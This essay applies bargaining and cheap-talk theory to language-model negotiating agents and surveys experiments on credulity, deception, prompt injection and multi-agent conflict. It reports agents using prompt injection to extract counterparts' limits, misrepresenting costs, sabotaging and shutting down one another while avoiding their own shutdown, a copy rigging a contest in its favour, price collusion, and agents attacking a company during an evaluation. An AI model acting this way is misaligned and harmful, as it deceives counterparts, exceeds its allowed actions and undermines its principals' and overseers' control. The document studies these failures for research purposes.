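An agent that always remembers it works for A can still believe B's false claims. The theory of cheap talk describes when a bargainer should believe an opponent whose messages can't be checked and don't directly affect the sender's payoff. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard analysis in 1982, and Fearon's proof that A makes the same demand whatever B announces applies similar reasoning to war.

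### When talk should matter

In a simple version of Crawford and Sobel's model, an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A decision-maker who doesn't know the number wants to choose a figure as close to it as possible, but the adviser wants a figure 0.1 higher. If the decision-maker took exact reports at face value, the adviser would inflate them, so exact reports aren't credible. The adviser can still credibly say whether the number is below or above 0.3. The decision-maker then chooses the middle of that interval, which is 0.15 or 0.65. When the number is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so lying never helps. If the adviser wants a figure at least 0.25 above the number, no message is credible and the decision-maker should ignore the adviser.

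When A and B divide a prize, B wants A to think A's own chance of victory is low, whatever the truth is, so A learns nothing from B's claims about its army. Their interests overlap on other questions. If A cares more about a harbour and B more about a mine, both can gain by saying so.

Exploitability is how much an opponent can worsen an agent's result by what it says, without changing the stakes. To measure it, researchers could have an opponent negotiate with the same agent many times, half the time in words and half with numerical offers only. The opponent's extra gain from using words measures the agent's exploitability. This gain should be zero if the agent is rational and the two sides' interests are fully opposed. The measure has to exclude true statements that the agent can verify, because a rational agent should respond to those.

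Shah and colleagues came close to this comparison when they removed conversation from their house sale, and the median prices hardly changed. They also found that some models, o4-mini most of all, claimed to have alternative deals that didn't exist. If these claims had worked well, prices should have differed more between the versions with and without conversation. But each model was negotiating against itself, and nobody had designed it to be persuasive.

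### Warmth, ruthlessness and injected instructions

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026) describes a competition at MIT in which entrants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents designed to win. The agents played each other in over 180,000 negotiations about the price of a chair, the terms of a rental contract and the terms of a job. The researchers measured how much value each agent claimed for itself, how much the two sides created together, how efficiently they negotiated and how satisfied the counterpart reported being.

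Warm (friendly and empathetic) agents did better on all the main measures. Their conversations contained more gratitude, positive language and questions, all of which were associated with reaching a deal. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value, but their conversations ran longer, and longer conversations more often ended without a deal.

One entrant told an agent called "The Art of the Deal" to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. In the running example, a deal can give A up to 0.2 more than war would. If A is ruthless and wins 0.18 of that 0.2, but half its negotiations fail, it gains 0.09 on average. This is less than the 0.095 it would gain by settling for 0.1 and reaching a deal 19 times out of 20.

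These negotiations may have failed for two different reasons. The ruthless agent may have demanded more than its counterparts could accept, in which case they were right to leave. Or they may have left an acceptable offer because of its tone, which is a response to cheap talk, since an insult doesn't make 0.52 worth less than 0.5. The competition doesn't distinguish between these causes. In a related experiment, *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), sellers conceded about three times as steeply to angry buyers as to happy ones, yet angry buyers almost never closed a deal, possibly because the prompt to be angry made the buyers themselves unwilling to settle.

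Warmth is different from sycophancy, as an agent called "Therapist 2.0" illustrates. Its prompt included the line "You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist", but also an instruction to use what it learned by listening to get as much value as it could. It reached deals, claimed value for itself and left its counterparts satisfied. A sycophantic agent might sound the same but accept 0.42. In the MIT Sloan article *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports that warmth alone was not enough and that agents also had to advocate for their own interests. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds that warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will put up with rudeness.

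An agent can also use warmth to exploit someone else's agent. Both sides can gain when friendly questions reveal that the tenant cares about the move-in date and the landlord about the length of the lease. But if friendliness only makes the other agent accept a lower price for a chair, the buyer gains at the seller's expense. Warm agents' success probably comes from some of each. Entrants chose their own prompts, so warm agents may also have had better instructions in other respects.

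NegoMate, the overall winner, prepared for each of its nearly 400 negotiations by working through its goals, the importance of each issue and the point at which it should walk away. A prompt of this kind scored highest in the negotiations where trading one issue for another could benefit both sides. It also told the agent to hide its reasoning, and its counterparts' satisfaction ratings were the second highest in the competition. This approach needs no deception, and an agent that has written down its walk-away point can check a persuasive offer against it.

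Another agent, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, which means putting text in a message that the receiving model treats as an instruction. It got its counterparts to reveal the offers they were prepared to make, then pressed them whenever they proposed anything worse for it. It was among the best agents at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12 percent for counterpart satisfaction, which lowered its overall score. The competition consisted of single encounters, so no counterpart could refuse to deal with it again. Vaccaro and colleagues say they did not systematically test injection or other tactics specific to AI, so the result shows that the tactic can work but not how often it does.

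In the bargaining model, an injection that only extracts A's limit wouldn't cause a war. A gets a poor deal, but B no longer has to guess A's limit, which removes one of Fearon's causes of war. An injection that changed A's limit would harm A more, because it could produce a bad agreement.

### Telling a liar from an honest source

Most deception in bargaining consists of ordinary false statements. Anthropic tested how well Claude models notice them. In each episode, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts because it couldn't observe the world itself. Each scout reported part of the truth, and one also lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one. Nobody warned the agent that any scout might be unreliable.

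Anthropic compared the agents with a rule that trusts everyone and a rule that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. As the dishonest scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent. Newer models generally did better. Anthropic says that every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but that the models were not disposed to act on this without prompting.

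This test is harder than bargaining in one respect, because an agent in a negotiation knows that its counterpart has a motive to mislead it. It is easier in another, because three of the four scouts were honest, whereas A's agent may have only B's word about B's army. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure how far a bluff would move A's estimate of its chances. But they suggest that a principal can protect a capable agent by giving it independent sources to compare with B's claims.

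*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) found that senders gained little by rephrasing a request, and that which agent received it mattered more. The experiment prohibited threats and deception, so this result applies only to honest persuasion. The paper also found that some fine-tuning made agents lose their tendency to refuse, which is better evidence of a training effect than a comparison between models from different companies.

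### Lies that did not pay

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studied honesty and credulity in bargaining. Pairs of agents running on the same model haggled over groceries such as rice and soap. For up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously sent each other a message and a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so a deal could always benefit both.

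The researchers varied which side knew the other's limit. In theory, an informed bargainer should capture most of the gain from trade. A seller who knows that the buyer would pay up to $2.00 can insist on a price just below that, while the buyer can only guess how low the seller would go. With all five models, the informed bargainer instead got the smaller share of the gain.

| Model | Uninformed buyer's share of the gain | Uninformed seller's share of the gain | Credulity of uninformed buyer and seller (0–4) |
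|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% | 2.58 and 2.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% | 2.28 and 2.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% | 2.25 and 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% | 2.31 and 2.51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% | 2.48 and 2.69 |

GPT-5.2 rated how credulous each uninformed agent was, on a scale where 2 meant that the agent weighed claims critically and 4 that it trusted them even against its own interest. It also rated the informed agents' honesty at between 1.01 and 1.26 out of 4, which means that they mostly misled without stating outright falsehoods, though some did lie. In one negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, an Opus 4.7 seller misrepresented its cost twice, once by claiming a minimum about $1 above the real one.

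The informed agents misled the uninformed ones, who were slightly too trusting but still got the better price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that this happened because the informed agents conceded towards the other side's ambitious opening offers. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* also found that opening offers largely determined the final agreements. In another passage, Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the prices to concessions by credulous agents, but their own figures contradict this.

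An agent can therefore have a high credulity score without being highly exploitable. It may accept a false claim about the price of rice and still hold out for a low price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues didn't run a version without messages, so their study can't show how much the lies changed the result, only that they weren't enough to overcome the informed side's weak bargaining.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit as buyer or seller. Training improved its prices and reduced its honesty in both roles, although nobody had rewarded it for lying. With one training method, the seller pushed the average price above the untrained buyer's limit. When a single trained model played both roles, it closed fewer deals than before and lost up to 14 percent of the available gain. In an example from that version, the messages were still bland pleasantries, and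 only the offers had become more extreme. The trained model's advantage may therefore have come from its offers and not from persuasion. Persuasion can matter elsewhere, since *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that untrained models did poorly against begging or insulting sellers.

### Skill and exploitation in a real market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured what people lose when a weaker model represents them. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded in an office marketplace without further instructions. Anthropic ran the market four times. In the run that counted, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5 and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other runs, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5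 instead.

In the mixed runs, employees with Opus made about two more deals than those with Haiku. Across all four runs, Anthropic estimates that Opus earned $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. These estimates may somewhat overstate Opus's advantage on price, because Opus might also have been better at finding good opportunities.

The employees did not seem to notice, and they rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them.

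An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking for $60 and attracting several bidders. In another run, a Haiku agent asked for $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. This is evidence of a difference in skill, but not necessarily of exploitation. Opus did better by setting a higher price and having more buyers compete, and it could have done the same against a perfectly rational Haiku. A buyer who pays $3 too much also hasn't made a bad agreement if they still wanted the item at that price.

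To separate the effect of an Opus agent's offers from the effect of its persuasion, researchers could record the offers it makes to a Haiku agent and then repeat them in the same order without the accompanying text. If Haiku got the same prices, Opus's advantage would come from its offers. If Haiku got better prices without the text, the difference would measure how much it lost to persuasion.

### What a believed bluff does to the dispute

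Suppose B falsely claims to have a new missile, and A's agent lowers its estimate of A's chance of victory from 0.6 to 0.45. The agent now thinks war is worth 0.35 to A instead of 0.5, so it accepts if B offers 0.35. This agreement avoids war but is bad for A, which gets 0.15 less than it could expect from fighting. A also loses if its agent makes the final offer. The agent thinks B would concede no more than 0.55, so it demands 0.55 when B would have conceded 0.7.

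Lies about the cost of war do less damage. If B claims that war would cost it nothing, A's agent concludes that B will concede at most 0.6, and demands 0.6 instead of 0.7. But the least the agent will accept depends on A's own chances of winning and costs, so it stays at 0.5. A credulous agent can therefore get a smaller share than B would have conceded, but it won't accept a deal that is worse for A than war.

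A bluff can still lead to war if B doesn't know whether the agent will believe it. B can safely keep 0.5 by offering 0.5. If it bluffs and offers 0.35, it keeps 0.65 if the agent believes the bluff and gets 0.3 from war if the agent doesn't. B therefore does better on average by bluffing if more than about 57 percent of agents would believe it, even though the rest fight. For the soft agents that accept 0.42, the threshold was 71 percent. B will take a greater risk of war here because a successful bluff wins it more.

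Third parties may be more dangerous than opponents. B normally wants A to feel weak, so that A concedes. A rival state that would profit from a war between A and B wants A to feel strong. If the rival persuades A's agent that A's chance of victory is above 0.8, the least the agent will accept rises above 0.7, the most B will concede. The bargaining range then appears empty to A's agent, and the dispute ends in war even though both sides would have gained from a deal.

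### Closing the channel

If A knows that its agent is credulous, it can stop the agent from reading B's messages and limit the exchange to numbers. According to the theory of cheap talk, A loses little by ignoring B's boasts. But B may also send evidence as text, such as an inspector's report or proof that it has mobilised its troops. This evidence is useless if the agent can't tell it from forgeries, and blocking all text removes information that could have prevented a war.

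The private information example from Fearon's theory can show what A loses when its agent is deceived. A thinks there is a three-in-four chance that war would cost B 0.3 and a one-in-four chance that it would cost B only 0.1. Suppose B's cost is low if it has large food reserves, and a B with reserves can show them to inspectors. A then demands 0.68 from a B that proves it has reserves, which leaves B slightly better off than war would, and 0.9 from a B that doesn't. If A's agent believes forged reports of reserves, however, every B without reserves will send one, and A will demand only 0.68 from it too.

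| A's arrangement | A's demand | Chance of war | A's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent recognises forgeries | 0.68 with proof, 0.9 without | 0% | 0.845 |
| Agent believes forgeries | 0.68 | 0% | 0.68 |
| A blocks all messages | 0.9 | 25% | 0.80 |

In this example, leaving a credulous agent exposed to messages keeps the peace, but at A's expense. A is better off protecting itself by blocking messages, even though this creates a one-in-four risk of war.

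No experiment has tested whether principals would do this, but some evidence suggests that receiving agents become less trusting on their own. *Verification Required* (2026) varied the credibility of messages between one pair of models, and the receiver became more suspicious and pessimistic as credibility weakened. Making the agent more suspicious isn't a complete solution. Anthropic's groups of agents failed in the opposite way when they ignored a member who had the decisive fact, and Anthropic warns that raising or lowering trust to fix one problem would worsen the other.

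A more selective filter would preserve some of the benefit. A could use a separate program that passes on only documents carrying a neutral inspector's digital signature, so that the negotiating agent never reads B's own words. B could still choose which documents to send. In *Verification Required*, a disclosure rule largely stopped the sender from inventing facts, but the sender began leaving out unfavourable ones. A can partly correct for this by assuming that whatever B leaves out is unfavourable, as it does when it demands 0.9 from a B that shows no reserves. A record of past behaviour also helps. In the simulated resource game of *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), lies were less effective when agents could see others' past actions.

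### How people compare

People can also trust messages too much, even when they know the sender's incentives, according to research cited in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026). But incentives still affect how people communicate. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) describes laboratory experiments in which less information passed between people when their preferences diverged, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. None of the experiments above tested people and models on the same lies, so they can't establish which are easier to fool.

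People and language models differ most clearly in how they respond to prompt injection. Walsh points out that people would probably recognise the injected request as inappropriate, whereas language models are designed to follow instructions.

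## Escalation and identical behaviour among copies of one model

The agents in the trade experiments could refuse a deal but could not attack each other. The Anthropic report that contains the test of the lying scouts also describes an experiment in which agents could fight each other and did. Three copies of one Claude model were told to translate the same Python program, one into Rust, another into Go and the third into TypeScript. All three could change the machine that held the program, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. Each model had 120 runs of up to four hours.

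Every model quickly assumed that someone was obstructing its work on purpose. The copies then sabotaged one another while protecting their own changes. They disabled each other's accounts, repeatedly shut down each other's programs and disguised hostile code as harmless.

Agents have also shut each other down without conflicting instructions. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a safety report published in June 2026, Anthropic describes the one case it had found in its monitoring of internal use. A software fault sometimes started several agents in the same workspace, where they shared files and a limit on requests. The agents were solving maths problems, so none had to fail for another to succeed. Many still shut down the others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly believed that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and stopping them for using certain words.

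### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the outcomes of the translation experiment into four groups: one agent won by force and locked the others out, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the run never settled. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs, whereas most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually reached some ending within two hours.

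The 98 percent figure measures only how the runs ended, not how much fighting came first. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. In many of the truces, the agents apologised in written notes, removed their hostile code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 copy wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

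A reversed lockout is hard to explain with the preferences in Fearon's model, because a side that has won the whole prize has no reason to give any of it back. The agent may have cared about the others' work, which the theory can describe with a different utility function. Or it may have locked the others out because of a mistaken belief, and reversed the lockout once it understood that they had legitimate instructions of their own.

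### Why the copies fought

Ignorance explains how the conflict began, but ignorance alone doesn't explain hours of sabotage. Each copy saw its changes disappear and did not know that anyone else had a valid reason to remove them. But Fearon's mechanism also requires a motive to misrepresent, and these copies had little to gain by hiding their instructions. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that they had no ready-made channel for messages. They could still leave notes alongside their changes to the program, and the copies that made peace often did so.

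People also mistake obstacles for enemies. Someone whose work keeps vanishing may suspect a rival before suspecting a mix-up, and if they retaliate, they give the other side a real reason to be hostile. Fearon's account leaves out errors of this kind.

The copies may also have followed their instructions too literally. In Anthropic's example, a person who asks for new shoes obviously also cares about the size and price. Similarly, a user who wants a program translated into Go also wants it to keep working. An agent that values only the translation ignores the damage done by fighting over it. The theory treats this as a principal-agent problem, like a negotiator who suffers none of the harm of war. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, links the experiment to overeagerness and expects that more aggressive reinforcement learning could let small mistakes cause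 surprising conflicts. If he is right, training is part of the cause, but the experiment did not test this.

The instructions also gave the copies no authority to compromise. An agent told to "translate this into Go" has no guidance on what to do if someone else wants Rust. A diplomat in that position would ask their government for new instructions, and some of the copies did eventually ask for a human. An agent that believes it may accept nothing less than the whole program has a reservation value of 1. Two such agents have no bargaining range, so the theory predicts a fight even if both are perfectly rational, and the mistake would be in their mandate.

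The copies in the experiment had administrator rights, so whichever acted first could lock out the rest. This further cause of war resembles the first-strike version of Fearon's commitment problem. Suppose two agents are dividing something worth 1, each would win it with probability 0.9 by striking first, and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Striking first is worth 0.8, so each agent needs a share of at least 0.8 to prefer peace, which is impossible because the shares can't add up to more than 1. One Mythos Preview copy considered revoking the others' access. It described this as "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed it against an endless conflict that would leave the program unusable.

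Every model had the same instructions, initial ignorance and administrator rights, so these cannot explain why Mythos 5 made peace and Opus 4.6 usually did not. Anthropic says the older models repeatedly failed to consider what the others wanted. The difference meets one condition for calling a behaviour a quirk, which is that models act differently in the same situation. But these models differ in ability as well as in post-training, and no people did the task for comparison.

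Anthropic reports only one version of the experiment, but varying the set-up could separate the causes. Researchers could tell some copies about the others at the start, give some permission to compromise, and have some work without administrator rights. If Opus 4.6 copies still fought after all three changes, the most likely explanation would be literalness or a tendency to see hostility.

### What the truces cost the users

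Copies of newer models can avoid conflict when the work is easy to divide. In another of Anthropic's experiments, up to 80 agents built a computer game together. In the largest groups, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few of these became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. The translation task was harder to divide because each instruction required the whole program to be in one language.

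In several runs, the Mythos 5 copies settled the dispute by comparing the program's performance in each language and agreeing to keep the fastest version. Like the drawing of lots that Powell discusses, such a contest gives an indivisible prize to one side without a fight, as long as the losers accept the result.

This contest was less fair than drawing lots would have been. The Rust copy reasoned in private that Rust would probably win, and reminded itself not to be seen choosing measures that suited it. It also called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript copies gave up the translations their users had asked for. They ran on the same model as the Rust copy, so they could presumably have predicted the result too, in which case agreeing to the contest amounted to conceding.

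Whether this agreement was bad for the copies' users depends on how much each user values each outcome, which Anthropic did not specify. Suppose each user values a program in their chosen language at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If each copy is equally likely to win a fight, and fighting reduces each user's payoff by 0.1, a fight is worth about 0.23 to each user and a fair draw is worth about 0.33. If Rust has a 90 percent chance of winning the contest and the other two languages have 5 percent each, the contest is worth only 0.05 to the Go user, who would be better off with a fight unless it reduced the payoff by more than about 0.28. But if the Go user mainly wants a fast program and hardly minds which language it uses, the contest may have been a good result.

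Anthropic calls the contest a "self-negotiated commitment device". A commitment device usually means something that prevents or penalizes breaking a promise, such as a bond. Nothing Anthropic describes stopped the losing copies from resuming their sabotage. They kept the agreement voluntarily, perhaps because they accepted performance as a fair standard or expected a human to read the record. The contest helped the copies choose a winner but did not solve the commitment problem. An agent trained to pursue its user's instruction more stubbornly could have kept fighting after it lost.

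*The Agents Called a Truce* argues that the copies should not have decided for themselves whether they had done what their users wanted. Its proposed remedies all restrict the agents from outside, and include limits on what an agent may change, a rule that stops the work when instructions conflict, and a separate check that the result is what the user asked for. Withholding administrator rights would also reduce the advantage of striking first. Giving one agent a title is not enough. In the game-building experiment, naming one agent chief executive in the prompt made little difference, perhaps because this agent had no real power to cancel the others' work.

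### Copies that choose alike

In Fearon's model, A and B decide separately. A considers what B is likely to do and chooses its best response. This is a poor description of two copies of one model in the same situation, because whatever leads one to a choice will probably lead the other to the same choice.

Anthropic gives several examples of copies of one model behaving alike. When 30 agents began building a game at the same time, 18 gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group was asked to create something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and agents with similar projects ran into similar problems.

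Shared habits cause problems when agents compete for something scarce. In one test, agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each began sending requests about 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. The agents could talk to each other, and they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic doesn't give the payoffs or the number of rounds. If the agents knew which round was the last, standard game theory would also predict that they would all defect, so the example is better evidence that the agents behave alike than that they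 made a mistake.

Similarity between agents can make the worst case much worse without changing the average number of wars. In the earlier example, wording shifts the limit of A's agent by up to 0.1, and a quarter of disputes end in war. If 100 states negotiate separate disputes and their agents' errors are independent, there will be 25 wars on average, and almost always between 15 and 35. If all 100 states instead use copies of one model and the same draft treaty, every agent makes the same error, so there will be either no wars or 100. The average is still 25, but insurers, allies and peacekeepers that have prepared for 25 wars can't expect to cope with 100.

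Copies also have difficulty breaking ties. The translation experiment would have ended peacefully if two copies had given up and one had carried on. If the copies don't communicate and each independently carries on with probability s, the chance that exactly one does so is 3s(1 − s)². This is at most 4/9, or about 44 percent, when s is one third. One stubborn negotiator and two flexible ones would reach that outcome every time. The contest helped because it chose between the copies using their one difference, the languages they had to use.

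Agents can also come to behave alike by influencing one another. Anderson discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Some of them justified continuing on the grounds that their peers were doing the same. He concludes that when one copy starts to misbehave because of its situation, others are likely to follow, and he recommends monitoring them with a different model, ideally from a different family. The same advice applies to a state that wants to check its negotiating agent, because a second copy of the same model may approve the same mistake.

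In practice, these effects should be weaker among agents that act for different principals. Anthropic expects such agents to have different histories and some of them not to be Claude models, but it still thinks they will behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

### When similarity prevents a war

Bargainers who think alike may agree more easily about who would win a war. In the running example, whether they do depends on whether the two agents make the same mistake about the facts or each makes the same mistake about its own side.

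| Mistake | A's chance of victory, according to A's agent | According to B's agent | Shares for A that both agents would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| Both overrate A by 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.85 |
| Each overrates its own side by 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.45 | None |

If both agents misread the same intelligence report in the same way, they can still reach a deal, although one that gives A a share above 0.70 is bad for B. They can't reach a deal if each is too optimistic about its own side, as happened with the two governments whose agents were sycophantic. The copies in the translation experiment also erred in their own favour, since each believed the others were the aggressors.

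Similarity can also give an agent a reason to cooperate. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a model plays a single round against a copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets nothing. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. According to causal decision theory, which considers only the effects of a choice, the model should defect, because its choice can't affect the copy's and defecting earns one point more whatever the copy does. Evidential decision theory also treats the model's choice as evidence of what the copy will do. Suppose the copy matches the model's choice with probability r, whether the model cooperates or defects. Cooperating is then worth 2r − 1 points on average and defecting is worth 2 − 2r, so cooperating is better if r is above 0.75.

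Training can push a model away from cooperation. Researchers had Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 answer each prompt 16 times, scored each answer by how well it would do against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above average. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, a cooperator scores about −0.07 and a defector about 1.07, so training reinforces defection. Yet the average score rises with cooperation, from 0 if all 16 defect to 0.5 in this mixed group and 1 if all 16 cooperate. The claim that it is irrational to cooperate with a copy of itself appeared in none of Kimi's answers before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards.

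The researchers call their set-up very simplified and think it very unlikely that developers will train commercial models in exactly this way. They suggest that other multi-agent training could have a similar but weaker effect. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 continues a trend in the opposite direction, as it is less inclined than earlier models to follow causal decision theory in related problems. But a model that endorses cooperation with its copies in a thought experiment may not cooperate when it represents a principal with something to lose.

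Cooperation between agents can also harm people outside the negotiation. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a simulated market, where they sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Human sellers can do this too, so the matching need not come from running on the same model. The sellers' principals gained from this cooperation at the buyers' expense.

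## Whether stronger models and better training remove these failures

Copies of Claude Mythos 5 made peace where copies of older models kept fighting, which suggests that these failures may disappear as models improve. On this view, developers will fix the quirks that cause them, and states that bargain through the improved agents will go to war only for the reasons Fearon gives.

The argument has three premises. More capable models must bargain better. The improvement must reduce the quirks themselves, not only raise the models' arithmetic or general skill. And competition must drive out the agents that still have quirks, because a state gains nothing from better agents if it keeps using a bad one.

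### Nine models against a rational benchmark

The supply-chain study *When LLM Agents Negotiate* strongly supports the first premise. A seller and a buyer bargain over a contract that sets a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the seller 30, and the buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. A buyer that expects high demand has a reason to pretend it is low, much as a state may hide its reluctance to go to war. The two sides take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both know how much value each side loses with every round of delay.

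The researchers worked out how perfectly rational players would bargain, then compared that with how nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained, across three capability levels. In the main comparison, each model negotiated against itself.

| Agents | Deals reached | Average rounds | Share of possible gain | Share left after the cost of delay | Deals that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
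| Strongest models | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Middle grade | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Weakest models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Rational players | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | – |

The deals that lost money are bad agreements in the strict sense, because the prompt told both agents to refuse them. The strongest models made none. But most of these deals look like calculation errors rather than quirks. In 79 percent of them, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn, and calculating expected earnings requires averaging over uncertain demand. Two older models that do not reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, made nearly all of them. The researchers add that an agent may instead have calculated correctly and ignored the instruction.

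The strongest models lose their advantage when delay is penalized, because they take the longest to agree. The penalty is partly artificial, since a round between two language models lasts seconds. It would be real if A and B were bargaining while their armies were already fighting.

Capable models also don't divide the gain as theory predicts. In theory, the more patient side gets most of it. When only the seller was patient, a rational buyer would have got 13 percent, but the models playing buyers got 40 percent. When only the buyer was patient, a rational buyer would have got 91 percent, but the models got 71 percent. All nine models leaned towards an even split. Buyers with high demand sometimes posed as buyers with low demand, but they did it least when they were impatient, which is when they should in theory do it most.

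Who gained also depended on which company made the model. When both sides used the same model, buyers got 38 to 42 percent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 44 to 54 percent with Google's and 53 to 91 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. The 91 percent came from Qwen3-Max, the strongest of the three Qwen models, so in that family the tilt towards buyers grew with capability. When Qwen3-Max sold to the best models from the other two companies, it kept only 27 percent of the gain. Its tilt towards buyers did not detectably change when the agents could exchange only numbers. The tilt looks like a quirk because it is stable and costs the seller's principal money, although the study can't show that post-training caused it.

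### Training for profit instead of approval

If rewarding models for pleasing raters causes some of these failures, a different reward might remove them. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, researchers trained a mid-sized Qwen model to buy products listed on Amazon and rewarded it only for the money it saved. The reward was (budget − price)/(budget − seller's cost). The buyer scored 1 if it paid no more than the seller's cost, and 0 if it spent its whole budget or ended without a deal. An offer above the budget ended the talks and scored −1. The seller was a copy of the same model without this training, and the program stopped it from selling below cost.

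In one test negotiation, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained model opened at $50, then said $56 was its maximum and paid it. The trained model opened at $10, moved to $25 and bought the bottle for $30, a score of 0.79. Across the whole test, the share of negotiations in which the buyer offered more than its budget fell from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. The trained buyer also learned to walk away when its budget was below the seller's cost.

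The researchers compared it with other buyers, the best of which was GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. They also tried sellers instructed to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost everything.

| Seller | Trained buyer's score | GPT-5.4's score | Trained buyer's deals | GPT-5.4's deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.77 | 0.40 | 92% | 92% |
| Begging | 0.70 | 0.38 | 77% | 89% |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 0.23 | 73% | 64% |
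| Unyielding | 0.12 | 0.03 | 40% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 75% | 91% |

According to the paper, the trained buyer kept 50 percent of the available gain when the seller was insulting, more than three times the 14 percent kept by the best general models. But GPT-5.4 kept 24 percent in the paper's detailed results, so the true ratio is probably closer to two.

The trained buyer's score fell by 35 percent when the seller became insulting, compared with 44 percent for GPT-5.4, though a rational buyer would ignore the insults. Some of each fall may have come from tougher offers, since a seller model instructed to be aggressive may also concede less. The training clearly produced a better buyer, but there is weaker evidence that it made the buyer much less sensitive to tone.

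The experiment also leaves several quirks untested. The buyer's instructions followed the same template in training and in the tests, so the scores don't measure sensitivity to wording. Each negotiation lasted at most six turns, so the agent had little time to drift from its role. Having a model reason for longer doesn't replace such training, since reasoning barely reduced echoing in the Salesforce experiment.

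Applying the method to war would be harder. The researchers could compute the reward because they knew the seller's cost and the buyer's budget. Nobody knows the true odds and costs of a war in advance, so developers would have to train A's agent in a simulation, and the agent would learn any errors in the simulation.

### Whether profit training creates new quirks

Early in training, the buyer learned that low opening offers led to better prices. It then made its offers so low that sellers refused, and the proportion of negotiations that ended in a deal dropped to its lowest point. The average reward levelled off instead of falling, because a few very cheap purchases made up for the failed negotiations. A developer who watched only the reward could have stopped training there and released an agent that needlessly failed to reach deals. With more training, the buyer raised its opening offers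 slightly, and the proportion of deals recovered to about 90 percent.

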